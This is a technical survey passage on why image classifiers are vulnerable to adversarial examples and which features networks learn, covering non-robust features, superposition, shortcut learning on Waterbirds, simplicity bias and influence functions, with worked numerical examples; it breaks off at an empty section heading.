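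A classifier that adversarial examples can fool may still have learned features that people would recognise, so Goodfellow and colleagues went too far in comparing networks to a "Potemkin village", an impressive façade with nothing behind it. An adversarially trained network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments scored 90.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 70.9% under attacks of length 0.5, so the photographs contain many robust features that a network can learn. Even the network trained with fixed targets seems to have learned some of the visible content. It gave the "next class" answer on 16.2% of ordinary test photographs, compared with about 6% if its errors had been spread evenly over the wrong classes. The adversarial changes themselves can also contain recognisable shapes. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes computed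 from several networks, and in one case the shape of a frog appeared.

### Artefacts or real patterns?

A feature can be useful without being a property of the thing in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that participants in the debate had wrongly considered only two options, signal and noise. He adds a third, the artefact, which is a pattern that the method of observation helps to create. For example, a lens flare carries information about where the light is coming from, so it isn't noise. But its shape depends as much on the lens as on the lamp, and it isn't one of the objects in the room.

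Buckner allows that non-robust features may be real patterns that people cannot see, rather than artefacts. Similarly, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people.

Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past success alone cannot justify predicting that the next one will be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped human senses to notice properties that support good predictions. Networks have no such history, so they may start from different properties, and Buckner considers it an open question whether some of these would serve science better.

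He proposes testing candidates by intervention, to see whether manipulating the feature changes the thing itself, and by triangulation, to see whether very different methods find the same feature. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran something close to the triangulation test. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with robust features and another with non-robust ones, both extracted from classifiers trained on labels. They trained networks on each version by four methods, three of which learn from images without labels, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. Under the worst of the four methods, training on robust features gave 79% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, and training on non-robust features gave 31%.

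That is evidence for the artefact view, but it isn't decisive. Training without labels does little to favour learning a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. Non-robust features also transfer well between architectures and training sets. The conclusion therefore depends on which methods the test varies, a difficulty that Buckner anticipated.

To forecast a classifier's failures, it is important to know whether the features it uses will still predict the label when conditions change. For example, lens flare may help a classifier recognize lamps but stop helping when the lens is changed. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on medical images with added noise, blur, altered contrast and similar defects. On tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 89% to 76% on clean images but raised it from 25% to 46% on degraded ones.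 It also helped on degraded images in three of the other four datasets, but not on chest X-rays for pneumonia. The researchers attribute the ordinary networks' weaker performance on degraded images to their reliance on non-robust features. That is plausible, but adversarial training may also protect against noise and blur in other ways, and the study did not test images from other hospitals.

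## Does adversarial vulnerability come from the data or the network?

If the data alone made a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples, a forecaster could work out the vulnerability before anyone trained a network. The experiments with mislabelled photographs show that the data matter, because ordinary photographs contain useful non-robust features, but they give no way to calculate how much they matter. To calculate that, Ilyas and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

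### A case that depends only on the data

In this problem, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The two classes therefore form clouds of points centred on μ and −μ. Both clouds have the same shape, which Σ describes by giving the variance in every direction.

The learner picks the μ and Σ that make the training data most likely, then classifies a new input by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the clouds are thin. Apart from constants, the loss on an input is its squared distance from the centre of its class, counted in standard deviations:

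(x − yμ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − yμ)

An attacker adds a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible, minus a penalty C‖δ‖². Here ‖δ‖ is ordinary Euclidean length and C is the price of length, so a higher C means a weaker attack. (The theorem in the paper prints the length unsquared, but its formula follows from the squared length.) C has to be above 1 divided by the smallest variance, or the attacker could gain without limit. The attack then raises the average loss by

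tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The formula is easier to read along the cloud's own axes. If the variance along axis i is sᵢ², the rise is

Σᵢ [(C sᵢ² / (C sᵢ² − 1))² − 1]

With two axes and C = 10, the loss rises by 0.47 if both variances are 1. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same total, it rises by 3.12, and the axis with variance 0.2 accounts for 3 of that. For a fixed total variance, the rise is smallest when the variances are equal.

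Ilyas and colleagues describe this vulnerability as a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's limit is on Euclidean length, while the classifier's output depends on distance in standard deviations. In the example, a step of 0.45 is one standard deviation along the thin axis but only a third of one along the wide axis. The thin axis acts as a non-robust feature because it is informative but a small step changes it substantially.

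Adversarial training on this problem finds the same μ but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where λ gets smaller as the permitted attack grows. With λ = 2, the variances of 1.8 and 0.2 become 2.71 and 0.93. The classifier now treats the cloud as rounder than it is, and relies less on the thin axis even though that axis helps it on ordinary inputs.

With enough data the learner recovers the true Σ, so someone who knows Σ and C can compute the vulnerability without training anything. But the formula does not include μ, and it gives the rise in loss, not the number of wrong answers. If the two centres are far apart, an attack can raise the loss a lot without changing any answers. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a similar problem in which ordinary training finds an accurate classifier that is easy to fool, even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. The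 vulnerability in that problem comes from the choice of training objective, not from the data.

### Changing the pixels but not the task

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give a starker example. Suppose that pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an image's class depends only on whether its first pixel exceeds ½. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε can fool the perfect classifier on a share 2ε of images. Now recode the images, one to one, so that the class depends on whether the average of all d pixels exceeds ½. A perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker can fool it on a share of at least

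1 − 1/(4dε²)

For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and ε = 8/255, the share rises from 6% to at least 92%.

The researchers then altered real datasets in ways that left the images recognisable, and trained new networks on each version. One alteration, saturation, pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1. On moderately saturated CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training gave almost the same accuracy as before. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Replacing photographs of clothing with outlines of their edges lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3%, but raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack from 65.3% to 86.6%. Even brightening or darkening the images changed robustness, so a result from one camera may not hold for another.

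The distance between classes, a simple statistic of the images, does not fully predict these differences. Ding and colleagues found that it tends to be larger in the more robust datasets, but when they rescaled three versions of a set of handwritten digits to have the same distance, the networks withstood attacks on 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6% of images. A forecaster can therefore expect the distribution of pixel values to matter, but still has to train a network to find out by how much.

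Later work has varied other properties. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared networks and defences on three datasets at several resolutions. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in all but one case, but the best architecture depended on the dataset and the resolution. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) used synthetic Gaussian data to study adversarial training when conditions change. Whether it helped or hurt depended on how well the features separated the classes and how strong the spurious correlations were.

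On the usual benchmark, CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the 46% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 is no longer a good result. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from a routine training run, and it scored 61.6% under attack and 87.8% on clean images. The two figures under attack are not strictly comparable, because Crawford and colleagues used an attack that had to produce one particular wrong class for each image, which is easier to withstand than an attack that can produce any wrong class.

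### Errors that belong to one network

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to build adversarial examples that do not depend on useful features. He trained a network on CIFAR-10, along with ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights. At each step, his attack changed the image to make the first network more likely to predict a wrong class and the copies more likely to predict the correct one. He then tested the altered images on newly trained networks. He also repeated the mislabelled-dataset experiment with fixed targets.

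| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy of a network trained on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The network trained on his images had learned their visible content instead, and gave the "next class" answer on 75.9% of ordinary test photographs. Crawford and colleagues used the same method to make examples that fooled only one network, and found them fragile. After the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training were applied, the network classified about 86% of these examples correctly, but it still misclassified 95% of those made with an ordinary attack.

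Nakkiran also built a dataset with no weak direction. Every image is all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels had made the network vulnerable. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the classifier was robust.

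In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had claimed some adversarial examples would remain even after a network's errors were repaired. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is solely responsible. Nakkiran's results don't contradict the team's claim, and they support the proposed link between transfer and useful features, since the examples that failed to transfer were the ones a new network learned nothing from.

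How common each kind is depends on the strength of the attack. Crawford and colleagues compared the average output of four extra copies of a network before and after each successful attack. If the average moved by less than 5% of the typical difference between the two classes, they counted the example as a flaw of the attacked network alone. For an ordinary network, such flaws made up 51% of successful attacks at a strength of 1/255, 10% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. The figure at 1/255 may be too high, because a weak attack on an image near the attacked network's boundary could succeed by changing a shared feature too little to move the copies' average output.

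The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. It cut the share of network-specific flaws at 1/255 from 51% to 9% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average length of the change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

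Engstrom and colleagues trained their fairly robust classifier in the ordinary way on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's features. They also cited it as evidence that ordinary architectures and training methods don't cause vulnerability on every dataset. Crawford and colleagues found that this robustness mostly disappears under larger attacks. Their version of the classifier scored 42.2% under attacks of 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the outputs of the copies, so the new classifiers had apparently learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them. This counts against treating a list of features as a fixed property of a dataset.

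### Features that share space

Superposition offers an explanation from inside the network. A layer with n units represents each input as a point h in n dimensions. Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and that the network represents it by a direction vᵢ of length 1, so that h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

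The sum on the right is interference. It is zero when all the directions are perpendicular, but an n-dimensional space can contain at most n perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the interference is small and the network can learn to ignore it.

An attacker can use the other features to change the reading of feature j by a large amount. With 100 directions in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two directions (the root mean square) is at least 0.2. If an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.1, in the direction that raises the reading of feature j, the reading rises by about 99 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2. That is twice the effect of feature j itself at strength 1. Random changes of the same size would typically move the reading by 0.2. The arithmetic is the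 same as in the example with 2,500 weak features, but here the other features need not be related to feature j.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. Such a network represents more features in superposition when each one is present less often. They trained 30 networks on data with different feature frequencies and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition. They also found that making networks more robust through adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit. In the networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

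Changing how often features occur also changes the data, so the first intervention doesn't isolate the network. Gorton and Lewis expect the change in the data to work against the trend they found, and the trend also appears in the adversarially trained networks, which were trained on data with the same feature frequencies. However, vulnerability doesn't depend only on the amount of superposition. It dipped when features lay in opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

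The researchers had no way to set the level of superposition in ResNet-18, an image classifier, so they could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition, not whether superposition changes robustness. They took versions of the network that had undergone adversarial training of different strengths. On each, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the first one's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which the researchers took as a sign of less superposition. This measure is indirect, because activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild, even if the features overlapped just as much.

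Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the number of dimensions available to an image classifier by putting a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. An attack that turns a truck into a car also shifts the scores for the other eight classes, and the researchers predicted those shifts from the overlaps between class directions. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional networks were poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones. But in networks without the narrow layer, the correlation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.79, when the researchers strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that leads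 the network to use fewer dimensions.

In their toy experiments, this geometry depended on the data. When features occurred independently, networks trained from different seeds arranged them differently, and an attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. Correlations in the training data can therefore help predict which attacks will fool a network before it is trained, provided the forecaster also knows the network's capacity.

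### Are the two accounts compatible?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that the two explanations are causally linked, because adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and so reduces superposition. He used the same toy networks but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four feature frequencies he tried. Ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those frequencies.

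The experiment's design made this result almost inevitable. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the attack's length was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm it. The network was also trained to reproduce its input, not to predict labels, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is faint, whereas Ilyas and colleagues also required it to be useful for classification. The experiment shows that the chain can occur, but nobody has yet traced it in a network trained on photographs.

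Both accounts can be true, because either cause is enough on its own. The Gaussian classifier is vulnerable even though it gives each direction in the data its own weight, without compressing any of them together. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the network had a dimension for every class, and attacks succeeded when it had fewer, so the data did not make every accurate network vulnerable.

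The accounts predict different results when a developer changes the network but keeps the data. If vulnerability comes from useful features that are easy to alter, adding dimensions to the network will not remove it. If it comes from interference between features, adding dimensions should reduce it, and Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 dimensions before its final layer and only ten classes to separate, yet it is still easy to fool. A shortage of dimensions for the class directions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in that network, although features in earlier layers may still interfere with one another.

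The vulnerability that networks share is easier to predict than the vulnerability specific to one network, and it dominates at the attack strengths that most benchmarks use. Nakkiran's example of black and white squares suggests also asking, before training starts, how many labels are wrong and how closely the developer intends to fit them. The input changes that fool only one trained copy of a network depend on that copy's random seed, so nobody can find them until the copy exists.

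## Which of several predictive features will a network learn?

Separately trained networks share weaknesses when they learn the same features, so a forecaster needs to know which features a network will learn. The training data often don't determine this. If most photographs of ducks show water and most of sparrows show trees, a classifier can reach a low loss by using the bird, the background or both.

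The obvious guess is that the network will use whichever feature predicts the label best. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain why this guess often fails by separating two properties. A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right label in the training data. If the labels y are +1 and −1 and the feature is a number z, the predictivity is

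ρ = P(y = sign(z))

A feature's availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input, is harder to define. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists half a dozen rival definitions of an easy or simple feature, including how few parameters a model needs to learn it and how well a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network. Paren expects the definitions to agree in most ordinary cases, since they all relate to how much information it takes to describe the feature.

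### Easy features against reliable ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, passed images of coloured, textured shapes through networks with random weights. A linear classifier could read colour most accurately from the networks' upper layers, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two of these properties each predicted perfectly. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape much more clearly than texture. Sometimes the less clearly represented property was harder to read than before training.

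The untrained network gave the right order, at least for two pairs of properties and two architectures. But the order doesn't hold for every set of images. Networks trained on ImageNet, for instance, classify mostly by texture rather than shape. A forecaster would have to measure availability on the dataset in question.

Hermann and Lampinen also compared an easy feature with a more reliable one. Their inputs were strings of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from half the bits, while extracting the hard feature from the other half required a nonlinear computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

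Hermann and colleagues varied the availability of two features, a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, by multiplying each by its own scaling factor. In tests where the two were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger factor. When the shortcut's factor was large enough, networks relied more on it even though it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little of this bias. One layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, an image classifier also relied too much on the larger object, which may help explain why backgrounds are such effective shortcuts.

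Hermann and colleagues derived that a very wide two-layer network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scaling factor and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has μ = 0.84. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature when that feature's scaling factor is more than 1.52 times the other's. The derivation assumes small noise and approximates the network's behaviour. It predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to, but not a failure rate.

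### Stronger patterns come first

Part of the explanation is that networks learn some patterns faster than others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the speeds for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs then splits into separate patterns:

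Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term links an input pattern v to an output pattern u, and the singular value s is the strength of the link. Write b for how much of a link the network has learned so far. In a network with two layers of weights, small gradient steps give

τ db/dt = 2b(s − b)

where a larger τ means slower training. Growth is slow while b is close to zero, then speeds up, and stops when b reaches s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. Take two links with strengths 3 and 1, both starting at b = 0.001. When the network has half learned the stronger link, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final value.

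This gives the order in which a linear network learns links, but a network with wide enough layers eventually learns all of them. It also doesn't rank two features that predict the same yes-or-no label, because with a single output, Σ has only one singular value above zero and both features belong to the same pattern. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network on one task, but warned that the match probably depends on the task.

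Researchers can rank features that predict the same label by how quickly a network will learn them, using the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In extremely wide networks, this table hardly changes during training. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) explain in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the table then determines the speed of learning. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error along the table's i-th eigenvector shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηκᵢt), where η is the learning rate, t the training time and κᵢ the eigenvalue. The network therefore learns fastest the features that line up with eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

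### Simplicity bias

A slow start matters more because some networks never catch up. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to use it as well as possible. The simplest feature was above zero for one class and below zero for the other. For the complex features, the two classes alternated in five or seven bands along a line.

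In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one linear feature and many five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the linear feature, even when there were 249 five-band features. Scrambling all the five-band features left the outputs almost unchanged. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the five-band features and reached 100% accuracy, so inability to learn them does not explain why the networks had ignored them.

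The bias can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature could give 100%. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95%. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks removed the bias.

Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for the same task, networks do use the photographs when the analysis keeps only a network's top-ranked components. Networks may therefore use the photographs more than their outputs suggest.

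Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real shortcuts are simple in their sense, meaning that a network needs few linear pieces to recognise them. It is hard to count the pieces needed for a real feature such as a lake.

### Gradient starvation

Why would a network fail to catch up? Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a mechanism for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Let m be the network's score for an example, positive when the answer is right. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its slope is

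1 / (1 + eᵐ)

With logistic loss, the gradient from each example is multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the network's score in favor of the correct label. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5. So if an easy feature raises the score to 5 by itself, the gradient for a harder feature in the same example shrinks to about 1/75 of its original size. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" and describes frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones in this way.

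Pezeshki and colleagues analyze a very wide network with two classes and two features. They prove that if training on one feature affects the other, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

One remedy is to penalise large scores during training, which keeps the slope of the loss from vanishing. It was tested on images of digits labelled by whether the digit was 5 or higher, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and a network trained with the penalty scored 68.4%. Both scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, so the penalised network had learned the colour as well as the shapes. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the penalty was tuned using the test conditions.

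Starvation isn't the only cause. Lim and colleagues prove that, in a linear network, making the penalty very strong leads to the same decision boundary as squared-error loss, and that this boundary can still depend mainly on a shortcut. They trace the problem to variation within groups of images. Suppose the groups have centres at right angles to one another, each at distance r from zero, and the same variance σ² in every direction. The weight that the trained network gives to the direction of a group with share π is, apart from its sign,

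πr / (σ² + πr²)

Suppose r = 1 and the images fall into four groups. Background and bird agree in two large groups, each with 47.5% of the images, and conflict in two small groups, each with 2.5%. With σ² = 1, the weights are 0.32 for the large groups and 0.024 for the small ones, and the network correctly classifies 76% of new images from the large groups but only 52% from the small ones. With σ² = 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, and the network gets nearly every image right. The same 95-to-5 split can therefore cause a severe failure or almost no errors, depending on σ².

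### Weighing fit against simplicity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, puts the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in a single formula. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to explain how a simple but wrong solution could win. In Bayesian inference, every setting of the weights has a probability that depends on how well it fits n training examples. Let Z be the total, before normalisation, for all settings near a solution with average loss ℓ. For large n,

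−log Z ≈ nℓ + λ log n

and the solution with the lower value is the more probable.

The coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the loss depends on one weight w as w², the permitted range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If it depends on w as w⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum and λ = 1/4. A simple solution leaves many combinations of weights free to vary, so its λ is low. With n examples, we can only rule out settings whose loss is worse than the solution's by more than about 1/n. The remaining volume is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is the term λ log n.

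Suppose a shortcut has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended solution and a λ lower by 5. The shortcut is more probable as long as

0.01n < 5 log n, or n / log n < 500

With natural logarithms, that holds up to about 4,200 examples. If the loss were only 0.001 higher, it would hold up to about 54,500. These figures leave out smaller terms in the formula.

The theory concerns Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that the solutions favoured by training change with the number of steps much as the probable solutions change with n. They cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers first approached a simpler, general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. These results fit the hypothesis but cover only one kind of task. The formula is also hard to use for forecasting, because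 estimating λ requires the solution's weights, which are not available before training.

### Predicting when a network will switch

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found a way to measure both sides of a similar trade-off. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A solution costs C bits to describe, plus D extra bits for each of N labels because its predictions are imperfect:

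total cost = C + ND

If a complex solution takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves 0.05 bits per label, it needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 20,000 examples. To estimate C for a feature, the researchers shuffled all the other features in the data, trained networks on growing amounts of it, and added up the excess loss from before the networks had learned the feature, so C is low for a feature that networks learn from a few examples.

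The experiments used handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a watermark, and varied how reliable or complex the features were. The predicted dataset sizes at which networks would switch features had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes, and the values were also close. In one set of tests, more data moved the networks from colour to shape, as a developer would want. In another, more data moved them from shape to the watermarks, which predicted the label well in training but would not do so elsewhere. Collecting more data can therefore either remove or create a reliance on a shortcut.

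This is a real forecast, since the calculation doesn't depend on knowing which features the final network relies on. However, it requires a list of the competing features, a way to shuffle each one separately, and many trained stand-ins. The digits met these conditions because the researchers had added the colours and watermarks themselves, but photographs don't come with a list of competing features.

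The theory also has no term for training time or training method. Paren trained networks to detect parity, which is whether an odd number of bits is on in a hidden subset of a string. For a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples could lower its accuracy because it learned more slowly. Transformers handled noisy labels better, while simpler fully connected networks learned complex features better when they had plenty of data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so architecture may not fully explain these differences.

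Which features a network learns also depends on the algorithm that updates its weights. Muon, a newer method than standard gradient descent, learns different features at more even speeds. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares the two methods on images of digits with a misleading pixel. Standard gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint but worse when it was bright.

### Birds and their backgrounds

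Researchers often test these ideas on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often in front of water and land. A forecaster could see from these numbers that the background might become a shortcut. But the background is less predictive than the bird, so a forecast based only on how predictive each feature is would favour the bird.

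*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the background to come first. If it matches the label in a share α of the images, a network initially learns it faster when

(2α − 1) × strength of background > strength of bird

With α = 0.95, the background needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird. But the analysis treats the two strengths as unknown, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular dataset meets the condition.

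Lim and colleagues measured availability on Waterbirds, using a kernel computed from the network. The labels that the shortcut would give had higher availability than the true labels, as their theory suggests. However, they had found those shortcut labels by inspecting a trained network's predictions, so their result explains a failure they had already seen. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

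Hermann and colleagues came closer to a prediction. They had found that networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and they hypothesised that making the background less available would shift reliance towards the bird. They enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or removed its colour, and trained new networks. Accuracy rose on pictures in which bird and background conflicted. They had correctly predicted the direction of the change but did not estimate its size.

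Failure rates are harder to predict because they depend on more than the proportions in the data. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network was right on 94.6% of all test images but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. Training on the same images with a variant of the penalty on large scores raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

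The choice of images within each group also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares networks trained on equal-sized subsets of Waterbirds. It measures accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classifies worst.

| Training subset | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 52.3% |
| Random, with more conflicting images | 63.7% |
| Same group sizes as the row above, difficult images | 52.2% |
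| Same group sizes again, easy images | 64.0% |

Adding images in which the bird and background conflict raised accuracy by 11 points, but choosing difficult images cancelled the gain. A forecaster who counted only birds and backgrounds would have predicted the same accuracy for the last three subsets.

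## Can errors be forecast from individual training examples?

Counting the images in each group can miss a 12-point difference in accuracy, as it did on Waterbirds, so a forecaster may have to work with individual examples. Data attribution does this by predicting a counterfactual, such as what a network's loss on a given photograph would be if developers removed 500 specific training images and retrained it.

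A developer can find out whether a trained network misclassifies a photograph by running the network on it. Data attribution is useful for networks that have not been trained, because it can forecast which errors a change to the training data would cause or fix. Retraining would also reveal those errors, but testing the removal of each of 50,000 images takes 50,000 training runs.

### The influence function

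The usual shortcut is the influence function, the derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight given to a training example. Statisticians developed it for small regression models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning.

Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ be the network weights that minimise it. Give one example z a little extra importance ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and suppose that the minimum moves by Δ. The slope has to be zero at the new minimum:

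∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The slope of R was zero at the old minimum, so after a small move it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian. Ignoring terms that contain both ε and Δ leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, or

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Each entry gives how fast the slope along one weight changes as another weight changes. An example's gradient shifts the weights only a little in directions where the average loss curves steeply, and much further where the loss is nearly flat.

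Removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting move by the slope of the loss on a test input gives

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

For robot policies, Agia starts from the same formula.

The mean of a list of numbers is a model with a single weight θ, fitted with the loss ½(x − θ)². For 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best θ is 4. The slope of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated effect of removing 10 is −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5. The estimate is too small because it divides by 5, the sum of the Hessians for all five numbers, while the sum for the remaining four is 4. With 1,000 numbers, the shortfall would be only 0.1%. It can be much larger in models with many weights. According to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), influence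 functions often get the pattern of the effects right but significantly underestimate their size.

Removing several examples at once introduces another error. The number 4 lies exactly on the mean, so its influence is zero, and the estimated change from removing 4 and 10 together is still −1.2, while the true change is −2. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that influences add up only because the formula is a first-order approximation, which misses interactions between the removed examples.

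### From simple models to deep networks

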